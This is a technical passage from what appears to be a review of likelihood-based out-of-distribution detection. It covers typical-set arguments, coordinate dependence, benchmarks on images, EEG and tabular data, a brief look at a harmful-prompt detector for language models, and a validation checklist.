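Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also try to show that the typical set hypothesis has implausible consequences. If the two distributions overlap, no test can separate them perfectly. This is true but weak, because the unavoidable error can be far too small to matter. Two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, overlap everywhere. A threshold at a distance of 40 from the origin separates them almost perfectly, because it is more than 20 standard deviations from the mean distance for either Gaussian (own calculation).

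Their other objection is that, when the supports overlap, a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than the right one. They showed this by treating a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and training a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted the samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its one-sided AUROC for CelebA portraits was 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density. The true density therefore isn't always the best detector, which is a problem for Bishop's rule whether or not SVHN and CIFAR-10 overlap. The experiment doesn't help much in deciding which explanation of the 2018 result is correct.

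Disjoint supports are also an assumption, one that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath call untestable. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise in either set of images would make both densities positive everywhere. On the other side, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if the supports were disjoint and the model perfect, house numbers would have a log-likelihood of minus infinity. Real models give them high likelihoods, which suggests that model error is at least part of the problem.

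### Evidence from simpler models

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that the failure does not depend on anything specific to deep networks. When they fit a Gaussian to pixels, the one-sided test fails on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and on other pairs, with an AUROC of 0.03 for CelebA against SVHN and 0.11 for TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10. They conclude that high OOD likelihoods may reflect how probability ordinarily behaves in high dimensions and are not clear evidence of a badly calibrated model. Their white-noise test supports this view because it detects many of the same OOD images using the same models.

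The reply is only partly convincing, because a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs. Someone who blames model error can accept the result and say that the Gaussian makes the same error as Glow.

Another of their experiments addresses the question more directly, because the true density was approximately known. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, and drew 80,000 samples from it to train other models. They then made outliers by setting half of the VAE's latent code to zero, which moves an input towards the mode. The true distribution gave these outliers higher density than its ordinary samples, and a PixelCNN++ trained on the samples reproduced this order. An energy-based model, a type that earlier researchers had praised for giving OOD images low likelihoods, separated the two groups much less clearly than the true density did.

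So a model can be correct when it gives outliers high likelihoods, and giving them low ones can be a mistake. The experiment can't show whether high likelihoods are correct for house numbers, because its outliers came from the same VAE as its training data. Wang and colleagues doubt that the question has a clear answer, because image datasets are far too small to determine the density in regions where they contain no images.

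### High density around simple images

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that the supports are probably disjoint but deny that poor fit explains the paradox. Their explanation relies on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data near a point can vary. A dataset of simple images has few such directions, and a model can assign very high density to the region around it even though that region holds almost no probability.

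They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The in-distribution part has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, like a flat sheet. The OOD part is wide in only one direction, like a wire, and has a thousandth of the total probability. The density at the centre of the wire is then about ten times that at the centre of the sheet. Each additional direction in which the OOD part is narrow multiplies its density by 10,000, so if it were narrow in three more directions than the in-distribution part, a weight of one in 100 billion would give the same tenfold ratio (own calculation).

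This also explains why the failure goes in only one direction. OOD images that are more complex than the training data occupy more volume. If the model assigned them high density, they would hold a large share of the probability, and the model would generate such images.

As evidence against poor fit, Kamkari and colleagues show that a flow trained on FashionMNIST assigns lower likelihoods to its own samples than to MNIST digits. The flow is by definition a perfect model of its own samples, so model error can't explain the difference. This proves that Bishop's rule can fail even when the density model is perfect, but not that it would fail with a perfect model of real clothing photographs.

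The two accounts disagree mainly about whether to call the model's error poor fit. Kamkari and colleagues say that the model departs from the true distribution in a region of tiny volume, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath say that a nearly perfect model can do so. Neither account explains by itself why that region contains images of house numbers, but both are compatible with the finding that flows respond to correlations between nearby pixels, which many kinds of image share.

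Intrinsic dimension seems to carry useful information. Kamkari and colleagues estimate it by counting the directions in which a flow's output changes noticeably when its latent code changes. They accept an input only if its likelihood and its estimated dimension are both high enough. This raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.073 to 0.951 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, and a developer can't identify that pair without OOD data.

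The dispute continues in recent work. *SCOPED* (2025) defines OOD inputs as those that are not typical, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) still attributes high OOD likelihoods to the typical set. Bomatter and colleagues list the typical set, model error and low-level image features as competing explanations but don't choose between them. On the present evidence, model error in a region of negligible probability is the more plausible explanation for house numbers, because it can hold even if the true distribution contains none. However, this explanation is nearly impossible to confirm, since a change of 0.01 nats in held-out likelihood is too small to notice.

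A developer can use the test without knowing which explanation is correct, because the false-alarm rate comes from held-out data and is the same under either one. The explanation matters when someone replaces the model. If the high likelihoods are errors, another model may not have the same errors, and the second threshold could become unnecessary or even harmful.

### Why the typical set?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also question the choice of the typical set. Many other sets are small and yet hold nearly all the probability, which is the usual justification for counting anything outside the typical set as unusual.

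If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but as with the 90% coin earlier, that sequence isn't typical. Suppose we replace one sequence in the typical set, say 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with the all-heads sequence. The new set is the same size but holds slightly more probability, because all heads is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times as likely as the sequence it replaced. By the original justification, the new set is better, yet it accepts all heads and rejects a typical sequence. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the typical set isn't the smallest set with high probability, only of the same order of size.

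The argument succeeds against that justification, but there is a better one. People distrust 100 heads in a row because they can imagine a coin that would produce it. If one coin in a billion has two heads, a run of 100 heads makes a two-headed coin about 1.3 × 10^21 times as probable as an ordinary one (own calculation). Hardly anyone would expect a coin that always lands 75 heads followed by 25 tails. Rejecting all heads therefore makes sense because of which alternatives are likely, and the definition of the typical set doesn't mention alternatives.

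### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise an objection that applies even if the model is perfect. A density depends on the coordinates in which someone records the data. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

Density rises where f squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart. But f loses no information, so each input is still the same object and should arguably be classified the same way. Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector's results should not depend on the choice of coordinates.

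The results of both likelihood tests can depend entirely on how the data is represented. Suppose the data is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each value is replaced with its percentile. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the density is 1 everywhere. The log-density of every input and the entropy are then both 0, so the gap between them is 0 and every input passes. Even the value 8, eight standard deviations from the mean, passes once it has become 0.9999999999999994.

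The same works in any number of dimensions, by replacing the first coordinate with its percentile, the second with its percentile given the first, and so on. If the original distribution is continuous, with positive density throughout a convex region, the result is a uniform distribution on a cube, where every batch of every size passes the typicality test.

Ordinary choices about how to store pixel values also have large effects. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a developer records their square roots instead, much as cameras compress bright tones. A uniform white image then gains ln 2 nats of log-density per value relative to a uniform image of brightness 0.25. Over 3,072 values, the gain is 2,129 nats, almost as much as the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow (own calculation).

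Le Lan and Dinh also show how an ordinary representation can mislead. In an image made of single-coloured pixels, almost all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many shades as the white ones, so each shade of black has about the same density as white. Both the one-sided test and the typicality test therefore accept white and flag only the dark grey, although most people would call the white pixels anomalies.

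Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that no change of coordinates can make a density of zero positive, so inputs outside the support stay outside it. A perfect model can therefore use density to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs in any coordinates, provided their supports are disjoint. This argument doesn't apply to a flow, because a flow gives every image positive density.

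The argument is also limited for discrete data, such as images with 256 brightness levels per value, because relabelling discrete inputs doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their proof doesn't carry over directly, but they point out that someone still has to choose the categories, such as how to split text into tokens. Resizing an image is a similar choice, though not an invertible one, and it strongly affected the earlier results on single portraits.

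A verdict of "typical" therefore depends on the representation of the data. The test can still be useful, since pixel values may suit a given problem well enough, but the developer has to justify that choice on other grounds.

### The wrong quantity

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that likelihood measures the wrong property from the start. A developer wants to know how probable it is that an input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds of this are

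[ p(x | OOD) / p(x) ] × prior odds.

A generative model supplies only p(x), the denominator of the ratio. An input with low p(x) may be even less likely under every plausible OOD source, and an input with high p(x), like the 100 heads in a row, may be much more likely under one of them. The ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

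Improving the denominator can even make detection worse. Li and colleagues consider in-distribution data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with the correct mean has a one-sided AUROC of 0.855. As the model's mean moves towards minus infinity, its fit to the in-distribution data gets worse, but its AUROC rises to 0.921 (own calculation). This happens because the model ranks larger values as more suspicious, and the OOD values tend to be larger.

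They found the same conflict in real data. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features that an image classifier computes for ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced the fitted covariances with a trivial one. As they did so, the model fit in-distribution data steadily worse but detected photographs from new classes steadily better.

In their example of cats and dogs, the model makes dogs look 100 times more unusual than cats only because the training pictures show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. This difference is irrelevant to a developer who wants to detect other animals and objects, and a model with just two categories, cat and dog, would suit that task better. But a developer who wanted to detect new breeds would need the finer model, so the right level of detail depends on what should count as OOD.

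The result of a typicality test depends on which property someone chooses to test. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, a typical point has a norm of about 55.4 and coordinates that average about 0. The origin is therefore highly atypical by its norm but typical by its average. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 has a typical norm, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high (own calculation).

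This critique is correct about what a likelihood can prove, but it doesn't include a method for finding p(x | OOD). Likelihood-ratio methods use a substitute, such as a model of general images or a compression program, and work well only if the substitute resembles the OOD inputs that arrive. A typicality test assumes that OOD inputs will have unusual likelihoods. The test is easier to apply because developers don't have to state this assumption, but that also makes the assumption easier to overlook.

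### What each verdict supports

If a developer has calibrated the test at 1% on held-out batches with the same structure as the batches in use, a rejection means that the batch's mean log-likelihood is further from the training average than in about 99% of genuine batches. This is evidence that something about the batch has changed, but that may be the resizing, the noise level or the dependence between inputs. The rejection doesn't show that the images depict something new or that a classifier will get them wrong, and it doesn't identify which inputs are responsible.

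The sign of the gap adds some information. A likelihood that is too high suggests that the inputs are smoother or simpler than usual, and one that is too low suggests that they are noisier or more detailed. The test discards the sign when it takes the absolute value, but a developer can easily record it.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a rejection. Earlier estimates put the detection rate for a single SVHN image (a house number) under Glow at 19–31%, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 10% of incoming images are house numbers and the rest are ordinary, a rejection raises the probability that an image is a house number from 10% to 68–78%, while a pass lowers it only to about 7–8% (own calculation).

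A pass on a large batch is stronger evidence, but only about the mean. If log-likelihoods are normal with equal spreads, a test at the 1% level on a batch of M inputs has a 90% chance of catching a source whose mean is shifted by 3.86/√M standard deviations. The shift is 3.86 for a single input, 0.77 for a batch of 25 and 0.39 for a batch of 100 (own calculation). A pass at M = 25 is therefore good evidence that the batch is not all house numbers, whose mean is shifted by about 1.7 standard deviations. It is almost no evidence against CIFAR-100, whose mean is shifted by about 0.14. A pass at any batch size is no evidence against a source with the same mean and spread.

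The test also assumes that a batch is in-distribution unless there is enough evidence against it, so a small or uninformative batch passes by default, which is questionable in dangerous applications. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that a safety-critical system should instead assume that inputs are atypical and require evidence before accepting them. They could not build such a test from a single training dataset and propose using additional datasets. Even then, acceptance would show only that the inputs have typical likelihoods, which very different images can also have.

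## Choosing and validating a test for a new kind of data

A developer with a trained model and no OOD examples has to decide what data the model should describe, whether to flag one tail or two, and which statistics to add to the likelihood. Published experiments can guide these decisions, but their results often do not hold for new data.

### Raw data or features

Pixel likelihoods depend mostly on texture and smoothness, so they barely separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest looking for a representation with lower entropy before running any likelihood test. One candidate is the set of features a classifier computes just before its output.

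In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) used ResNet-18 image classifiers from OpenOOD, a public benchmark suite, to turn each classifier's training images into feature vectors. They trained a diffusion model on the vectors and computed log-likelihoods by following each vector's path to noise, as with a continuous flow. A second score used only the latent term of the log-likelihood. For a third, the diffusion loss, they compared the model's errors in predicting added noise across the classifier's five most probable classes, and treated an image as normal if the error was clearly lowest for one class.

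All three scores are one-sided. The table compares their AUROCs with the best of six OpenOOD detectors that use the same classifiers. In OpenOOD, an OOD set is near or far depending on how much it differs from the training data. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is a near set and SVHN is a far one.

| Training data | OOD sets | Best of six | Log-likelihood | Latent term | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
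| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood of features performs close to the best detectors, and the inversion disappears. The AUROC for SVHN was 0.933, compared with 0.105 for the pixel flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained. A second threshold would probably lower the AUROC, which the equal-spread formula predicts would fall from 0.933 to 0.875 (own calculation). The "best of six" column overstates how well the competing detectors would do in practice, because a developer would have to pick one in advance and each of the six was best in exactly one row.

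On ImageNet-200 the diffusion model's likelihood did badly, and Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. A Gaussian with independent features did better, with 0.71 on the near sets and 0.77 on the far ones. It took under a minute to fit on a laptop processor, while the diffusion model took about 19 hours on a GPU. On CIFAR-100, the likelihoods of held-out images had shifted away from those of the training images, probably because of overfitting. A typicality test on such features should therefore estimate the entropy from held-out data.

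Järve and colleagues also prove that ranking inputs by in-distribution density gives the highest possible AUROC if OOD inputs are uniform over the representation. They suspect that some transformation can always make OOD inputs uniform. That may be true, since a change of coordinates can reshape almost any density. But finding the transformation would require knowing the OOD distribution.

Features can also fail to capture the shift that a developer wants to detect. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* tests this on brain recordings with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's classifier features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the features' spread and correlation. When the researchers filtered out low frequencies, the AUROC was 0.35 for the mildest filter and 0.29 for the strongest, so heavier distortion made the recordings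 look more normal. When they filtered out high frequencies, the AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.54. SITN, the goodness-of-fit test on latent noise, used a flow trained on the raw signal and reached 0.87 and 0.99 on the strongest versions of these two shifts, respectively.

Classifier features are therefore better for detecting new kinds of object, and raw data is better for detecting faulty sensors or wrong settings. If both are risks, a system can run a detector on each type of input and combine the p-values.

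### One threshold or two

The second threshold is useful only if some OOD inputs are likely to get unusually high likelihoods, which seems to be rare in tabular data. Kim and colleagues ran experiments on 47 tabular datasets using NICE, an early and simple flow. The one-sided test scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it scored 0.465 and eight of the 13 rival methods also scored below 0.5.

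That count is better evidence than the result from their formal definition of an inversion, which no dataset met. The definition requires most rivals to beat the flow, and each of those to beat it by at least a set margin, which they varied from 0.3 to 0.6. No rival beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset, so no dataset could have qualified. Lowering the margin to 0.002 still produced no cases, but a single rival that beats the flow by less than the margin is enough to rule a dataset out.

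With the same flows, the typicality test had an average AUROC of 0.818, against 0.858 for the one-sided test. The typicality test ranked ninth or lower among the 14 methods on 30% of the datasets, compared with 6% for the one-sided test. It clearly helped only on Yeast, where the AUROC rose by about 8%. The equal-spread formula predicts almost exactly that rise, from 0.465 to 0.502 (own calculation).

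Kim and colleagues explain the result partly by dimension. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's split into misfit and entropy implies that an accurate model gives OOD inputs higher likelihoods on average when their source's entropy is below the training data's by more than the divergence. If the features are independent, the average gap in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of features, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. For example, if each feature raises the log-likelihood of OOD inputs by 0.1 nats on average relative to in-distribution inputs, with a standard deviation of 1 nat for both, the one-sided AUROC is 0.38 with 20 features and below 0.0001 with 3,072 (own calculation).

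To check this on images, they reduced each image to fewer, roughly independent components before training a flow. For CelebA against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.12 with 1,024 components to 0.47 with 30. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.31, so dimension can't be the whole explanation. Their other explanation is that columns in a table are less correlated than pixels. They estimated the number of directions in which the data really vary. This was at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four image datasets, and between 39% and 81% of the number of columns for four of the tables. They warn that tables with many strongly correlated columns, such as gene-expression data, may behave differently.

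For brain recordings, the better test depends on the shift. Filtering a recording, or resampling it so that it looked smoother, raised its likelihood, while shuffling the channels or changing the reference electrode usually lowered it. In the EEG benchmark, the one-sided test scored below 0.5 in 18 of the 30 conditions. The typicality test scored higher than the one-sided test in all 18 and lower in the other 12.

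A developer can look for this problem without any OOD data by simplifying ordinary inputs, such as by blurring them, filtering them or replacing them with a constant, and computing their log-likelihoods. In the brain recordings, the segments with the highest likelihoods had completely flat channels. If simplified inputs have log-likelihoods well above the normal range and could plausibly occur in use, the test needs two thresholds. Otherwise, a one-sided test is the better default.

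### Which statistics to add

The EEG benchmark, from August 2026, compares the main scores on data other than images. It uses recordings from more than 2,300 people at Temple University Hospital (TUAB) and 1,122 at Chung-Ang University Hospital (CAUEEG). Each input is two seconds of signal from 19 channels at 100 Hz, or 3,800 numbers, about as many as in a CIFAR-10 image.

The researchers trained a continuous flow on each dataset by flow matching, in which a network learns the direction from noise to data. They then altered the test recordings in five ways: a sampling rate that was too high, shuffled channels, a different reference electrode, a filter that removed low frequencies, and a filter that removed high frequencies. Each alteration had three versions. The table gives averages over the 15 conditions, with ranks among these four methods only (own calculation).

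| Method | TUAB, AUROC | TUAB, rank | CAUEEG, AUROC | CAUEEG, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided likelihood | 0.52 | 3.4 | 0.51 | 3.6 |
| Typicality | 0.69 | 3.0 | 0.74 | 3.4 |
| DoSE | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| SITN | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 1.4 |

With the same architecture and the same shifts, DoSE gained 0.02 over typicality on one hospital's data and 0.09 on the other's. Its benefit is therefore hard to predict even for similar data. SITN was best in all 15 conditions on TUAB and in nine of the 15 on CAUEEG, where DoSE was slightly better in the other six. The two researchers who ran the benchmark also helped to develop SITN, so an independent replication would be valuable.

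Some individual results were weaker than the averages. For example, when the researchers removed frequencies below 2 Hz from the TUAB recordings, typicality scored 0.504 and SITN only 0.604.

For a flow on images or long signals, SITN is the best first choice on present evidence, and DoSE is a second score that takes little extra compute if the developer is already computing likelihoods. Neither suits a small table well. A table with 20 columns gives SITN only 20 numbers to test, and their order is usually arbitrary, which makes the power spectrum meaningless. With NICE, the volume factor is constant, so DoSE's three statistics reduce to one.

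None of these scores predicts well whether a classifier will misclassify an ordinary input. The classifier's own confidence is a better predictor. Confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.52 for detecting altered TUAB recordings (own calculation), but rejecting the least confident 12% of ordinary recordings raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%. Using SITN and confidence together gave 84.1% accuracy, both on ordinary recordings and on a mixture in which half had the wrong sampling rate. This combination rejected 13% of the ordinary recordings and 56% of the mixture.

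Anyone still collecting data can also use a result from the EEG benchmark, where recordings from more people improved detection more than the same number of extra segments from people already in the training set.

### Text and language models

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of typicality to prompts for language models. Its method, T3, uses three encoders to turn each prompt into vectors, rather than computing the likelihood of the text. For each encoder, it computes four statistics that describe how the prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of known safe prompts. It then fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to these 12 numbers, much as DoSE does with its own statistics, and flags prompts that fit poorly. The training data were about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones.

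In the reported results, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive texts in the OffensEval benchmark, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. On a hate-speech benchmark, the figures were 3.5% and 61.7%.

However, the safe and harmful texts came from different datasets. The safe ones were mostly instructions written for an AI assistant, and OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector that only recognised tweets would score just as well. The AUROC of 0.998 on human-resources policy violations has the same weakness, because the safe prompts were general ones. Harmless texts from the same source as the harmful ones would be a better control. Ganguly and colleagues do report 75% fewer wrongful refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. This suggests that T3 responds to more than a text's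 source.

Two of the four statistics also depend on a prompt's nearest neighbours among the other test prompts. A prompt's score can therefore change with the other prompts in the test set, so a developer should test T3 on a realistic mixture of prompts.

Ordinary likelihood tests on text embeddings have had modest results. Kim and colleagues used a one-sided likelihood test with a flow and got AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.65 on two collections of news and newsgroup texts, and 0.50 on film reviews.

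### Why the usual image pairs mislead

The standard image pairs have the same problem as the tweets and instructions. A Gaussian fitted to pixels can separate most of the pairs by texture alone, so Wang and colleagues built two benchmarks in 2020 that change image content while keeping texture similar.

The first uses CIFAR-10 as training data. Its OOD set is CIFAR-100 with the vehicles and all non-insect animals removed. The table gives AUROCs, including those of the compression-corrected likelihood.

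| Model | One-sided | Typicality | Compression-corrected | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian | 0.56 | 0.59 | not tested | 0.60 |
| VAE, 64 latent dimensions | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| VAE, 512 latent dimensions | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The white-noise test did well only when applied to what a VAE failed to reconstruct.

The second benchmark uses images from the image generator BigGAN. The OOD images are samples from two ImageNet classes, and the in-distribution images are interpolations between those classes. Averaged over three versions of this benchmark, the one-sided test ranked between 1.7 and 2.0 among the four tests for each of the three deep models, while typicality ranked between 3.3 and 3.7. On the standard pairs, typicality had ranked ahead of the one-sided test for every model, so a developer who relied on those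 pairs would have picked the worse of the two tests for this task.

The compression correction also failed on one version, where it couldn't separate the two sets at all with an autoregressive model. The correction relies on high-likelihood OOD images being simpler than the training data, but the OOD images in this version were slightly more complex.

Wang and colleagues conclude that it may be best to develop tests for this setting problem by problem, using whatever the developer knows about likely outliers. Low-level shifts can still matter. Wang and colleagues point out that X-rays from different hospitals can differ in ways that mislead a diagnostic model, even when the medical content is the same.

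### A validation checklist

1. Measure the false-alarm rate on held-out data that played no part in training the model or setting the threshold. Split the data by patient, camera or site, because inputs from one source resemble each other. In the EEG benchmark, a threshold set for 1% false alarms rejected 1.5% of ordinary segments from new participants. If false alarms within a patient have a correlation of 0.1, then 10,000 segments from 100 patients give about as much information as 917 independent ones (own calculation).

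2. Measure the detection rate at the chosen false-alarm rate, since a good AUROC can hide a poor one. Small samples leave this figure uncertain. With 100 OOD examples, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of about ten percentage points either way (own calculation).

3. Try several plausible shifts at several strengths, and look at the worst result as well as the average. Altering copies of the held-out inputs, as in the EEG benchmark, ensures that nothing else differs between the two sets. If the OOD inputs come from another dataset, put both sets through the same processing. Include a shift that simplifies the inputs and one that changes only their content. Keep one shift aside until the design is final, because a test chosen for its results on known shifts may do worse on others.

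4. Train the model several times. Bomatter and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.943 to 0.949 for SITN's AUROC on SVHN, but they trained only one flow per dataset, so the interval leaves out variation between training runs. Bergamin and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.026 across five runs. With that much variation, two methods that have each had one run need to differ by about 0.07 before the difference means much (own calculation).

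5. Recalibrate when the normal data drift. If the mean log-likelihood of ordinary inputs moves by half a standard deviation, a 1% false-alarm rate becomes 2% for single inputs but 47% for batches of 25 (own calculation). Both the entropy estimate and the threshold then need new held-out data, and someone should confirm that those inputs are ordinary. Suppose 2% of them are OOD and more extreme than every ordinary input. A threshold set for 1% false alarms would then fall in the middle of the OOD scores, and about half of such inputs would pass from then on.

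Anomalies in the training data seem to do less harm, at least with tabular data. When Kim and colleagues raised the proportion of anomalies from 1% to 5%, the AUROC of their one-sided test fell by 0.02 to 0.04 on three datasets.
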